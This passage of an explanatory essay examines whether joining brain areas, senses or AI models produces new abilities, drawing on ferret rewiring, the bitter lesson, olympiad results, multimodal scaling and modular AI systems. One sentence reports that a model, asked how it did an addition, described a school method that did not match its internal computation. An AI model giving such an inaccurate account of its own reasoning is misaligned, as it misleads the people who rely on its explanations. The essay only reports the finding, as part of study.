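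Examples of things people fail to learn won't refute him either. He observes that an old computer chip is still a general-purpose computer, even though it may be unable to finish a calculation in our lifetimes. He thinks a better test is whether brains can build complex specialised circuits during a single life.

### Ferrets with eyes wired to their auditory cortex

The best-known test of this used ferrets, whose brains are very immature at birth. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, studied 17 adult animals, six of which had surgery the day after birth. The surgeons cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex, and destroyed one of the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eyes. Those fibres grew into the auditory thalamus instead, so the auditory cortex developed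 with signals from the eyes.

Many cells in a normal visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular tilt. Cells that respond best to the same tilt form patches, and in places the patches for different tilts meet around a point like the vanes of a pinwheel. Sharma and colleagues found the same kinds of cells, patches and pinwheels in the rewired auditory cortex. Its cells were as selective as those in normal visual cortex, but the map was cruder, with larger and less regular patches. It had about 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in visual cortex.

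*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes a related experiment on whether such animals can see with this cortex. Researchers trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets recognised lights as lights even when they had to rely mainly on the new pathway, and they largely lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired cortex. They could also tell broad stripes from narrow ones, though less sharply than through the normal pathway.

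Cannell concludes that auditory cortex can become visual cortex just by receiving visual data. Makin and Krakauer are more cautious. The light-detection task didn't require the animals to tell one tilt from another, so it doesn't show that they used the new map for anything. The auditory and visual areas also have much the same basic circuitry, and may carry out the same operations on whatever signals reach them. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked if the fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure.

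The two sides agree more than they seem to, since Cannell's theory roughly predicts that several senses share operations, but they disagree about how far this extends. Makin and Krakauer think inherited structure limits what each area can become, even in early life. They point out that most children who have a stroke around the time of birth develop lifelong disabilities, which would be surprising if any healthy area could take over any function. Some of these children develop normal language using the right half of the brain, but the areas they use already help with language in most people.

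Cannell also cites blind people who navigate by making clicks and listening to the echoes, which they process partly in "visual" cortex. Makin and Krakauer suspect that this kind of extra activity comes from inputs that sighted people also have but that are normally weak.

Even on Cannell's reading, the ferrets are an awkward example for an argument against added modules, because they developed a visual module in an unusual place as a result of researchers giving their brains a new input. Sotala and Valpola use the same evidence to argue for an exocortex. They assume that most of the cortex runs variations of one algorithm, so engineers wouldn't have to copy hundreds of different algorithms before extending a brain.

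### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton bases the objection on the history of AI. He writes that researchers tend to build their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helps at first. Later the programs stop improving, and a simpler method that makes better use of computing power overtakes them.

Researchers had designed chess programs around the way people understand the game, but massive search beat Kasparov in 1997. Search also succeeded at Go twenty years later, helped by programs that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract in the 1970s, and deep learning later moved further away from such built-in knowledge. Early vision programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes chosen by their designers,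 while modern networks learn what to look for.

Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling cost of computation. Suppose a hand-made system always scores 60, while a learning system starts at 30 and gains 10 points each time its computing power doubles. The learning system catches up after three doublings and is ahead after the fourth. If a research project ends after two doublings, the hand-made system will still be 10 points ahead, and the researcher will have good evidence for favoring it even though the learning system would do better with more computing power.

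He concludes that people should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or other agents, and build in only methods for discovering such things. Yudkowsky's code sense, by contrast, would require a designer to know in advance which features of a program matter.

The vision networks Sutton praises are an exception, because they have some built-in structure. A convolutional network applies the same small detector at every position in an image, on the assumption that a cat in the left corner looks much like a cat in the right. This leaves far fewer weights to learn. Connecting every pixel of a 100-by-100 image to each of 10,000 units takes 100 million adjustable weights, while one 3-by-3 detector used everywhere takes nine.

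Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) removed most of this assumption in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*. Their network did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but as well or better when trained on 300 million. This supports Sutton, but it also suggests that a designed module would be worth having when training data is scarce. AI systems had an enormous amount of program code to learn from, but a system with an entirely new sensor would start with no such archive. A good guess about the structure of the sensor's data might save years of collecting it.

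A general method can also produce a narrow system. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one algorithm, but it had a separate network for each game. Sutton's examples are good evidence that learning works better than hand-coded knowledge, but much weaker evidence that a single network for everything will beat several networks that have each learned one domain.

### Kelly's squirrel

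In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) doubts that one system can be best at everything. He thinks even human minds are bundles of abilities, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and several forms of memory, rather than general-purpose, and that other animals have different bundles. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but most of its other abilities are weaker than ours. Kelly expects artificial minds to face the same engineering trade-offs as a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs passably but none as well as the proper tool.

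This is a problem for the general learner and for anyone who hopes to add modules to a mind without impairing the abilities it already has. In *Cross-Modal Plasticity Results in Increased Inhibition in Primary Auditory Cortical Areas*, Mao and Pallas (2013) report that when visual inputs invaded the ferrets' auditory cortex, its tuning to sound and its map of sound frequencies got worse.

A ferret has a limited amount of cortex, but a machine's owner can buy more hardware. If a new module takes a tenth of a fixed amount of memory, the older modules have to manage with the rest, but they lose none if the owner adds enough memory for the new one. The trade-off then becomes a question of how much the owner will spend, although the new module may still compete with the others for attention or for time on a shared channel. Kelly offers his maxim as an analogy with engineering and doesn't try to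 measure how large the trade-offs are.

He expects people to invent modes of thinking found nowhere in nature, much as they invented aircraft with propellers and fixed wings, and to combine these modes to solve problems that human minds can't. He objects to calling the result "superhuman" because he thinks no single system will do everything better than people do.

Kelly also predicts that a system that does everything won't match specialised ones at their own jobs. Programming and competition mathematics now have records long enough to test this.

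### Programming without a code sense

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares hand-made and learned methods on the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. For the 2024 contest, the company gave its general reasoning model o1 extra training in programming and surrounded it with a procedure that people had designed:

1. Split each problem into the parts for which the contest awards points.
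2. Generate 10,000 candidate programs for each part.
3. Group the candidates that give the same outputs on a set of test inputs.
4. Rank the groups and submit up to 50 programs per problem.

This system scored 213 points, placing it near the middle of the human contestants. OpenAI later gave the same problems to a newer model, o3, without the specially designed procedure. With the same limit of 50 submissions, o3 scored about 396, enough for a gold medal.

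The newer model also checked its work by writing a second program that was slow but simple, running both, and comparing the outputs. It learned this strategy in training, without OpenAI's researchers programming it in. The strategy is one way to deal with Yudkowsky's two Fibonacci programs, though by deliberate testing rather than perception.

o3 was trained with much more computation than its predecessor, so the comparison doesn't show that the designed procedure was useless. The procedure helped the older model, and then a better model made it unnecessary, which is the sequence Sutton describes.

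General models have since done well against older contestants too. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that its general reasoning models had solved all 12 problems at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best university team solved 11. Each team has three members, so the models were compared with small groups. Contest problems are short and have definite right answers, unlike most work on a large piece of software.

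Yudkowsky's prediction relied on a designed code sense, but general models have beaten most human contestants in programming contests without one, so it isn't necessary for programming very well. Such a sense might still make programming more efficient or reliable.

### Three years of the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2024, two specialised systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof had learned by trial and error to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they scored 28 of 42 points. A gold medal took 29, according to McKay's *Google DeepMind's AI Scores Silver at International Math Olympiad*.

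The two systems were linked only loosely. AlphaProof solved three problems for 21 points, and AlphaGeometry 2 added 7 points by solving one more, but no problem needed both systems. People also had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) reported a gold-medal score for Gemini Deep Think, a version of its general language model. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. It solved five problems and scored 35 points, and OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models. However, Google DeepMind had specially prepared Gemini by training it on additional proofs and giving it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems.

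In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score of 42. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants matched that score. Xiaohongshu said its result was the first perfect score by a large language model under official grading. An investor reported perfect scores for four other models, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents had graded those.

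General models therefore overtook this pair of specialists within a year, which counts against Kelly's prediction but doesn't show that joining specialists was a mistake. The problems change every year, and the 2025 models benefited from another year's progress and much more computation. Joined systems also improved. Aristotle, which Achim and colleagues described in 2025, combines a search for formal proofs, a language model that reasons informally and a separate geometry solver. It also solved five of the six problems from 2025, so the two approaches did about equally well that year.

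The contest provides little evidence about abilities beyond the human range. The maximum score is 42 points, and seven teenagers earned it, so a system can at best tie with them.

### Modules that nobody designed

Even successful general learners contain specialised parts. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, examined 18 language models with a method neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They looked for units that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of made-up words. Switching off these units badly damaged the models' language abilities, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen units did much less damage. Some, but not all, of the models also had units specialised for reasoning or social understanding.

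Specialised parts can work together inside a trained network too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates that the total is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. Neither is enough alone, because several numbers are near 92 and many end in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

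The workspace-like structure that researchers have reported in some models would be a more general kind of learned link. Such findings narrow the dispute. Critics can say that nobody needed to add the modules, and proponents can say that a general learner built some without being instructed to, presumably because they were useful. However, a network can learn a module only for information it receives, so someone still has to supply any new sensor.

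Many developers now use a compromise called a mixture of experts, mainly to save computation. They divide parts of a network into smaller networks, the "experts", and add a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each piece of text.

People choose the number of experts, but each one's role is learned in training. In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Jiang and colleagues found no obvious difference in which experts their model used for mathematics, biology and philosophy. The routing seemed to depend more on grammar and layout, such as the indentation in program code. If these divisions work best, a human designer would probably not have thought of them, which is Sutton's point.

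### Calculators and proof checkers

General models still use outside tools, partly because the tools can need far less computation. A language model does about two arithmetic operations per active weight for each piece of text it produces, so a model with 37 billion active weights does about 3.7 trillion operations to work through a multiplication that takes 50 pieces of text. An ordinary processor can multiply two large numbers with a single instruction. Even a general model that never made a mistake would do this arithmetic far less efficiently, so Kelly's trade-off still applies.

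Proof checkers are useful because they are reliable. A model that writes in ordinary language can produce a convincing proof with a gap, and a human expert may need days to find it. The proof checker Lean rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow. AlphaProof and Aristotle both depend on Lean, though someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

A tool of this sort is a module by any reasonable definition, and people designed and attached it. The chatbot with a calculator gained only what the calculator could already do, but adding a proof checker to a language model achieves more. A system that reliably delivers checked proofs of difficult theorems needs both, because Lean's checker can't come up with a difficult proof and a language model can't guarantee that its own proof is sound.

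## Whether joining senses gives new abilities or only better precision

A language model and a proof checker do different jobs, so together they can do something neither can do alone, but two senses often do the same job. When you pick up a mug, your eyes and your hand both estimate its width, and combining the two estimates mostly gives you a more precise one.

### The rule for combining two estimates

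Suppose your eyes judge the mug's width with a typical error of 3 millimetres, and your hand with a typical error of 4. If σ stands for the typical error (the standard deviation), the best possible combination of the two follows this rule:

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

1/σ² = 1/9 + 1/16 = 25/144  
σ = 12/5 = 2.4

Averaging the two estimates, with each weighted in proportion to 1/σ², gives a combined error of 2.4 millimetres, smaller than either alone. Here sight gets 64% of the weight and touch 36%. If the estimate is 80 millimetres by sight and 85 by touch, the best estimate is 81.8.

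According to *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs*, the rule holds only if neither sense is biased on average and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. *Temporal representation impairment in developmental dyslexia for unisensory and multisensory stimuli* explains that the improvement is greatest when both senses are equally reliable. If sight and touch each err by 3 millimetres, their combined error is about 2.1 millimetres. If touch erred by 30 millimetres instead, the combined error would be 2.99 millimetres, hardly better than sight alone. Adding more senses also brings diminishing returns, since it would take a hundred equally good, independent senses to cut the error to a tenth.

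Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people follow this rule in a 2002 experiment. They asked people to judge an object's size by sight, by touch or by both, and added noise to what people saw. *The effect of active hand movement on visually perceived depth direction* describes how people relied more on touch as sight became less reliable. Judgements made with both senses were more precise than those made with either alone, and about as precise as the rule predicts.

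Either sense can judge size alone, so combining them does not create a new ability, though it could still make a task possible. If a job requires an error below 2.5 millimetres, neither sense in the mug example is good enough alone, but the two together are. However, looking twice would reduce the error to 2.1 millimetres if the errors in the two looks were independent, so sight alone would be more precise than sight and touch together given the same number of measurements.

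### Random-dot stereograms

Seeing depth with two eyes is different. Around 1960, Béla Julesz, a researcher at Bell Labs, began making pairs of pictures in which neither picture contains the shape that people see:

1. Fill a grid with black and white dots at random.
2. Make a copy.
3. In the copy, shift a square block of dots slightly to one side.
4. Fill the gap with new random dots.

Each picture alone is noise, with every dot equally likely to be black or white, whichever block of dots Julesz shifted. But when each eye sees a different picture, most people see a square floating in front of or behind the background.

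This is synergy in the same strict sense as with the two coins. If someone shifts either a square or a circle, chosen with equal probability, each picture alone gives 0 bits of information about which shape was shifted, while a sufficiently detailed pair gives almost the whole bit. Looking at one picture for longer wouldn't help, so extra computation can't explain the gain.

A person with sight in only one eye could find the square by slowly comparing the two printed pictures dot by dot, while others simply see it. The stereogram is therefore good evidence for the argument from linking, because connecting two inputs replaces slow reasoning with perception. But humans already have this connection, so the ability is new compared with what each eye can do alone, not with what humans can do.

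### A third colour pigment

Colour vision also depends on a comparison. A cone, the type of eye cell used for colour vision, responds more strongly to some wavelengths than to others, but also to brighter light. Suppose one type of cone gives a response of 10 to a green light and 5 to an equally bright red light. If the red light becomes twice as bright, the response to it also rises to 10, and an animal with only this type of cone can't tell the two lights apart. Another type might respond to the green light with 8 and to the brighter red light with 20. An animal with both types can distinguish the lights by comparing the responses, even when their brightness changes.

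Ordinary mice have two cone pigments and, as *Cone Opsins and Inherited Retinal Disease* notes, can't distinguish red from green. Jacobs and colleagues (2007) bred mice with the gene for a human pigment that responds to longer wavelengths. Some of the females had the human pigment in some cones and the mouse's own in others. The researchers showed the mice three coloured panels and rewarded them for choosing the one that differed. After thousands of trials, the best of these females chose correctly about 80% of the time on colours that ordinary mice couldn't distinguish, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

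Sotala and Valpola cite this experiment as evidence that the cortex can make sense of a new source of information. *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images* gives a more cautious interpretation, because an animal can tell two lights apart without gaining a new dimension of colour. For example, a mouse might notice that one light looks speckled because neighbouring cones respond to it differently. The same article mentions that adult monkeys with two cone pigments also learned to make new colour distinctions after gene therapy gave them a third, so an animal doesn't need the extra pigment from birth.

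These experiments support the evolutionary argument for new faculties, since adding a part led to an ability. But the part was only a pigment, and the rest of the visual system needed to use it was already there. Most humans also have this ability already.

A person with a fourth type of cone could in principle see colour distinctions that other people can't. Some women carry genes for four types, but the fourth usually makes little difference. Gabriele Jordan and colleagues reported in 2010 that only one of the 24 carriers they tested behaved on every test as though she had an extra dimension of colour. An extra receptor evidently doesn't give a new ability if its signal is too similar to the others or the brain doesn't use it.

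### Compass belts and artificial echoes

A compass belt gives people information that their own senses don't provide. It has a ring of small motors around the waist, and the one closest to north vibrates. In *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (2023), Schmidt, König and colleagues trained 27 people with such a belt for six weeks. The trained group and 26 people who had no belt then explored a virtual town for two and a half hours. The belt wearers were better at pointing north and at pointing from one place in the town to another.

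The comparison group had neither the belt nor the six weeks of training, so part of the difference may come from practice in thinking about directions. A person with an ordinary compass could also find north, but the belt gives this information constantly, without the wearer stopping to look. The belt also seems to have helped people build up knowledge of the town, which a compass reading doesn't contain.

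Researchers test whether people merge a new sense with an old one by measuring whether people are more precise with both signals than with the better one alone. The rule for combining estimates predicts this gain if people merge the signals, but not if they switch between them.

Negen, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *Bayes-Like Integration of a New Sensory Skill with Vision*, trained 12 adults to find a cartoon whale in virtual reality. They heard a click and its echo, which came later when the whale was farther away. Untrained people did worse using the echoes than they would have by always pointing to the middle. When trained people also saw a blurry visual clue, the variance of their errors was 16% lower than with the better clue alone. Perfect combination would have lowered it by a further 26%. People still benefited when the researchers changed the pitch of the click, and they relied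 less on a clue when it became less reliable. Earlier theories had suggested that learning to combine signals like this would take about ten years of daily experience.

A larger study, *Learning new perceptual skills* (Scheller, Aston and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It tested how precisely 78 people judged the depth of squares made from random-dot stereograms. They were taught that a tone's pitch also indicated depth, in 336 trials that took about an hour. With two familiar clues (the difference between the eyes' images and the size of the square), 52 of 70 people were more precise than with the better clue alone, and the group came close to the best possible result. With one familiar clue and the new tone, only 31 of 63 were more precise, and the group as a whole gained no precision.

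People did use the tone, and 50 of 55 gave it more weight when the researchers made the visual clue noisier. Scheller and colleagues think many of them were switching between the clues. *Bayesian Alternation during Tactile Augmentation* (Goeke, Planera and colleagues, 2016) describes similar switching in untrained adults who sat blindfolded on a rotating platform while a device signalled the rotation by touch.

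Scheller and colleagues suggest that some people can merge a new signal after an hour and others can't, but the evidence is weak. About half of the people looked better with the tone and half looked worse, which is what measurement error alone would produce if the tone had helped nobody. People's scores were somewhat consistent between two sessions, but one of the two statistical tests of that consistency fell just short of the usual threshold for the new tone.

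The two studies differed in training time as well as in the signals they used, so more practice might have produced a gain. Even then, the gain would have been in precision, because people could already judge depth by sight and the tone also conveyed depth.

### Training one AI model on several kinds of data

Developers can train one model on text, images and sound together, hoping that each kind of data helps with the others. But each kind also uses some of the model's limited capacity, leaving less for the others.

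Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, measured both effects in more than 250 experiments. They used "loss", which is a measure of how badly a model predicts its data, and compared a joint model with separate models that had seen the same amount of each kind of data. In simplified form, their rule is:

joint loss = average of the separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

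C is the benefit from what the two kinds of data have in common. The last two terms are the harm from competition, which shrinks as the number of weights N and the amount of data D increase. Suppose the benefit is 0.10. If the harm is 0.15 in a small model, joint training makes the model worse by 0.05. If the harm falls to 0.06 in a large model, joint training makes the model better by 0.04.

For speech and text, Aghajanyan and colleagues predicted that the two effects would balance at about 28 billion weights and 45 billion tokens (the small pieces into which a model's data is divided). They trained models with 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion weights, and the largest did better than separate speech and text models. They call this "synergy", but a model could do better simply by learning the same facts from both speech and text, without gaining any information that only the combination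 provides.

Training on one kind of data can still interfere with learning another. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues ran 268 experiments with text, images and sound for *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026). They estimate that adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens sets back text learning about as much as removing 51 billion text tokens. Images interfered even more with sound, while sound had almost no effect on text or images. Text helped models understand images but made them worse at generating images.

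A better score at predicting text after training on images doesn't prove that a model has learned to connect images with text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that real photographs and videos made models slightly worse at predicting text, while simple images such as plain backgrounds and noise made them better. Random noise contains no facts about the world, so the improvement from it can't come from learning what words refer to.

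### Replacing the pictures with blanks

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same 250 billion text tokens and added up to 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text. Average scores on 16 text tests hardly changed, but the larger models became better at text-only questions about mazes and maps.

The pictures may not have caused this, since the models had also received extra text and extra training. To address this, the same researchers trained pairs of models on identical text in the same order in a later study, *More Than Seeing* (2026). For one model in each pair, they replaced every image with blank padding of the same length, so both models received the same number of tokens.

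The two versions again had similar average scores on general language tests. At the largest size, the model that had seen real images did better more consistently at working out locations, navigating and planning from written descriptions. Its advantage was less consistent for geometry and everyday physics. This is fairly good evidence that the pictures themselves improved verbal reasoning about space. But both versions had this ability to some degree, and even the largest model had only about 3 billion active weights. Wu and colleagues also point out that the statistical fits behind their training-loss results don't show whether repeated training runs would agree.

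These models learned to predict text but, unlike those of Khandelwal and colleagues, never had to generate images. This may partly explain why images interfered less with their text. Varied training data can also be more useful than a larger amount of one kind. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports that models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images, together with more general data, answered such questions better than models trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

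### Learning from pairs

To learn an ability like the one in the stereogram, a model needs examples in which both inputs appear together. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, tested this with a puzzle about images and recordings of four digits each. The model had to produce a four-digit answer:

- The first digit appears only in the image.
- The second appears only in the recording.
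- The third appears in both.
- The fourth is the last digit of the sum of one digit from the image and one from the recording.

The fourth digit is the two-coin problem with ten-sided coins, so neither the image nor the recording is any use alone.

Models could learn the first three digits partly from unpaired images and recordings, but no number of unpaired examples helped with the fourth. In this puzzle, even paired examples made no difference until the model had at least about 2,900 different pairs and had seen pairs about 40,000 times, counting repeats. With ten passes through the data, it therefore needed about 4,000 different pairs. If all the pairs came at the start of training, the model learned the fourth digit and then forgot it.

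Ma and Narayanan also examined two sets of questions about photographs. In one widely used set, they estimate that only about 6% of the useful information requires both the question and the picture. Most of the rest is available from the question alone, because a question such as "What colour is the banana?" has a likely answer. In the other set, the task is to decide whether a sentence is true of two photographs, and the designers made sure that neither the sentence nor the photographs alone would give the answer. Models typically needed about 2,500 pairs before they did better than guessing on this set, and in some training runs they never did.

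A high score on questions about pictures may therefore be weak evidence of synergy. The results also suggest that connecting two trained modules isn't enough to produce a new ability. The joined system has to learn how their information fits together, and it can't learn this from separate texts and images, however many it has.

### Drawing while reasoning

People often sketch a diagram when a problem is hard to solve in words, and an AI model that works with images could do the same. *Visual Sketchpad* (Hu et al., 2024) let models write short programs that drew lines, graphs and marks on images, and then look at the results. This improved performance by an average of 12.7% on mathematics and 8.6% on visual tasks over strong models that couldn't draw.

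Zhou and colleagues (2025) created MIRA, a benchmark of 546 problems for which a picture of an intermediate step should help. When they gave models the right pictures, scores rose by about a third on average. The models didn't draw those pictures, so this shows that they can use a good sketch but not that they can produce one.

*Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) describes a model that does generate its own pictures as it reasons. This helped on tasks such as paper folding, where shapes are hard to track in words, but gave no clear advantage on simple mazes. A wrong sketch could also mislead the model. Drawing seems most useful when a picture makes the next step easier to see, as the squares of dots did for the sum of odd numbers. People already use sketches this way, so drawing gives AI models a link that humans have.

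### Sleep recordings and lung cancer

Medicine is a more promising place to look for abilities beyond the human range, because a patient may produce more signals than any doctor could study in detail. SleepFM, a model from Stanford University and its partners, learns from overnight recordings of brain activity, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing. During training, it matches each signal with the others from the same moment, so it learns how they normally go together. In a 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Thapa and colleagues describe training it on about 585,000 hours of recordings from roughly 65,000 people.

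SleepFM used recordings from a single night to predict which diseases people would later develop. Thapa and colleagues measured its accuracy as roughly the chance that it puts two patients in the right order of risk, so guessing gives 0.5. SleepFM scored 0.85 for dementia and 0.84 for death from any cause. Sleep specialists use these recordings to identify sleep stages and breathing problems, but they don't normally use them to predict dementia. Predicting disease this way may be an ability no human has, although age alone is already a good predictor of both outcomes. A fair test would compare the model with the best doctor given the same recordings.

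Brain signals were most useful for neurological and mental conditions, breathing for respiratory and metabolic ones, and heartbeat for circulatory ones. Combining the signals usually worked best, but that doesn't require synergy, since each signal could contribute separate evidence.

A smaller study of lung cancer gives separate scores. Vanguri and colleagues (2022) used scans, tissue samples and genetic data from 247 patients to predict who would respond to immunotherapy. The score is again the chance of ranking two patients correctly:

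| Information used | Score |
|---|---|
| Number of mutations in the tumour | 0.61 |
| PD-L1, a protein measured in tumour tissue | 0.73 |
| Scans, tissue and genetic data combined | 0.80 |

The combination scored highest, but with so few patients, the uncertainty ranges of the top two scores overlap. If two independent measures scored 0.61 and 0.73 and their values followed bell curves, combining them would give a score of about 0.75, just as combining two independent estimates of a mug's width gives a more precise estimate than either alone. Independent evidence from the scans could account for the remaining gain.

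Emmanuel Mignot, one of the researchers behind SleepFM, said that the most informative signs in sleep came from contrasts between signals, such as a brain that looks asleep while the heart looks awake. If neither signal looked unusual alone, that would be synergy, just as you can tell whether two coins differ only by seeing both.

This is difficult to confirm because adding signals also adds data. Four signals from 10,000 nights provide as many recordings as one signal from 40,000 nights, so a fair comparison would need a single-signal model trained on 40,000 nights. That model would also have to be trained separately, because the part of SleepFM that reads brain signals has already been trained to match them with heartbeat and breathing.

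In another test, researchers could keep the amount of data the same but replace each patient's heart signals with those of another patient who later developed the same disease. Each signal would still be typical of the disease, but the heart and brain signals would no longer match. If SleepFM's predictions became worse, the model must have been using the relationship between heart and brain. Ma and Narayanan estimated the synergy in their questions about photographs in a similar way, by exchanging questions that had the same usual answer.

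## Whether joined specialists solve problems that none solves alone

SleepFM has only a few kinds of signal to combine, but a mind with many skills has an enormous number of possible combinations. With 1,000 skills, the number of ways to choose five is:

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion

Suppose two specialists have 1,000 skills each and none in common. Each alone has 8.25 trillion possible combinations of five skills. Together they have twice as many skills but about 265 trillion combinations, 32 times as many as either has alone. About 94% of these combinations need skills from both specialists.

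Most of those combinations are probably useless. Few problems require, for example, Portuguese, long division, plumbing, irony and a knowledge of beetles together. One person with 1,000 skills already has far more combinations than they could try in a lifetime, so having more doesn't automatically help. A joined system benefits only if it can use a combination it has never practised when a problem requires it.

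### Skills that never appeared together

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that large language models can combine skills in ways they did not see in training. Suppose a model learns from 10 billion passages, each of which uses five skills from a set of 1,000. The passages contain at most 10 billion combinations, or about 0.12% of the 8.25 trillion possible. If the model can handle even 10% of all combinations, at least 815 billion of those must be new to it.

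Their argument for expecting this rests on three assumptions:

- There is a fixed set of skills, and understanding a passage takes a random handful of them.
- Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a passage, and its mistakes on them closely track its avoidable mistakes in predicting text.
- Avoidable mistakes fall at a steady rate as models and their training data grow, as earlier experiments found.

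Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of passages. Because the skills are spread over the passages at random, the mistakes can't be concentrated on a large share of the skills, so the model must be reasonably good at most of them. A larger model misunderstands only 5%. If we join its passages in pairs, about 10% of the pairs will contain a mistake, the same share as for the smaller model's single passages. The same calculation therefore applies to pairs of skills.

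Arora and Goyal estimate that avoidable mistakes roughly halve when a model and its training data both become ten times larger. By their reasoning, the larger model should be about as good with pairs of skills as the original was with single skills. After another tenfold increase in both, it should be about as good with groups of four.

The weakest assumption is that passages use skills at random. Real writing about contracts often requires knowledge of law and hardly ever requires knowledge of knitting. Arora and Goyal allow for different kinds of text, such as news and science, but still assume random combinations within each kind. Their guarantee also covers only text like the training text. A model could therefore do well on common combinations of skills and badly on rare ones, where an unnoticed link between two fields would be.

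### Joining up to 32 language models

Arora and Goyal's theory is about a single model that learns everything. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, tested what happens when people join models that different groups have trained. They contacted 236 researchers and obtained 61 language models. They kept the 32 that did best on a set of trial questions, most of them small by current standards, and joined between 2 and 32 of them by 14 methods. The methods are of three kinds:

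- A router chooses which model should answer each question, or which should write the next part of an answer.
- The models exchange text, for example by reading one another's answers and revising their own.
- The researchers combine the models' numerical weights. This requires models of the same design, so they first trained copies of one 7-billion-weight model to imitate each of the 32.

Feng and colleagues then found that joined systems solved over 15% of the problems that all 32 models had failed individually. Since a model that fails once may succeed on a later attempt, the researchers also sampled the best single model 32 times. This improved its results by only 0.84%, 2.27% and 3.69% on the three sets of problems, and every joining method did substantially better.

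That is the most direct evidence so far that joined models can do what none of them does alone, but the control leaves some other explanations open. The control gives more attempts to only one model, and a different member might have solved some of the problems on a second try. The three joining methods that ranked highest overall also retrained the models' weights. The members had no such training when they failed, so some of the gain may come from the training rather than the joining. If a problem has four possible answers, a blind guess will be right a quarter of the time, even when 32 models have got it wrong.

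Other comparisons address some of these doubts. Feng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 405B, a model with more weights than all 32 members together, extra training on the same kinds of task. It improved in most areas but still did worse than the best joined systems. They also let it revise its answers or reason for longer, until it had used as much computation as whichever of the three best methods used the most, and it still did worse. However, Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so these results don't show that a group of small models can match the best models of 2026.

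The advantage varied widely. On reasoning tasks, the best joined system scored 79.7%, compared with 75.7% for the strongest competing model. On safety tasks, the scores were 69.0% and 56.6%.

Another test compared systems made of eight copies of one model with systems made of eight different models. The systems with different models performed 14.5% better, averaged over four joining methods. This is good evidence that the differences between models matter, because every system had the same number of them.

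Routers, by contrast, often got worse as the group grew, because more models gave them more ways to choose badly. Feng and colleagues also replaced two of eight models with models trained to be harmful. A router that relied on descriptions of the models sent between 82% and 93% of questions to those two, and its score on a truthfulness test fell from 65% to 19%. Two methods that compared or combined the models' answers showed no similar decline.

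Feng and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's individual score and how much it helped a group. This makes sense if a strong model's knowledge mostly overlaps with that of the others, while a weaker model adds something they lack.

An earlier experiment shows more clearly what each part can contribute. In *LLM Augmented LLMs*, Bansal and colleagues (2024) joined a model that had memorised the numbers assigned to thousands of made-up words with another that could do arithmetic. The task was to work out sums written in those words. Alone, the first model got 0.7% right and the second got none. The researchers left both models unchanged and trained only a set of connections between the two models' internal layers. The joined system got 84.3% right. The training examples used only about a fifth of the words, so the connections had learned something more general than a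 list of answers.

Neither model has this ability alone, but any person with the word list could easily do the task. The researchers designed the task to need exactly two parts, and they trained the connections on examples of it.

### Fifty-four specialists

Many practical tasks also need several skills, but nobody can say in advance which ones. In *The Wealth of Agents*, Hanjie, Jimenez and colleagues (2026) used GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that may involve searching the web, reading a spreadsheet and interpreting a picture. They used AI models to simulate 54 developers, each of whom built a specialised agent. A coordinating model then divided each question into smaller jobs, and a router gave each job to an agent.

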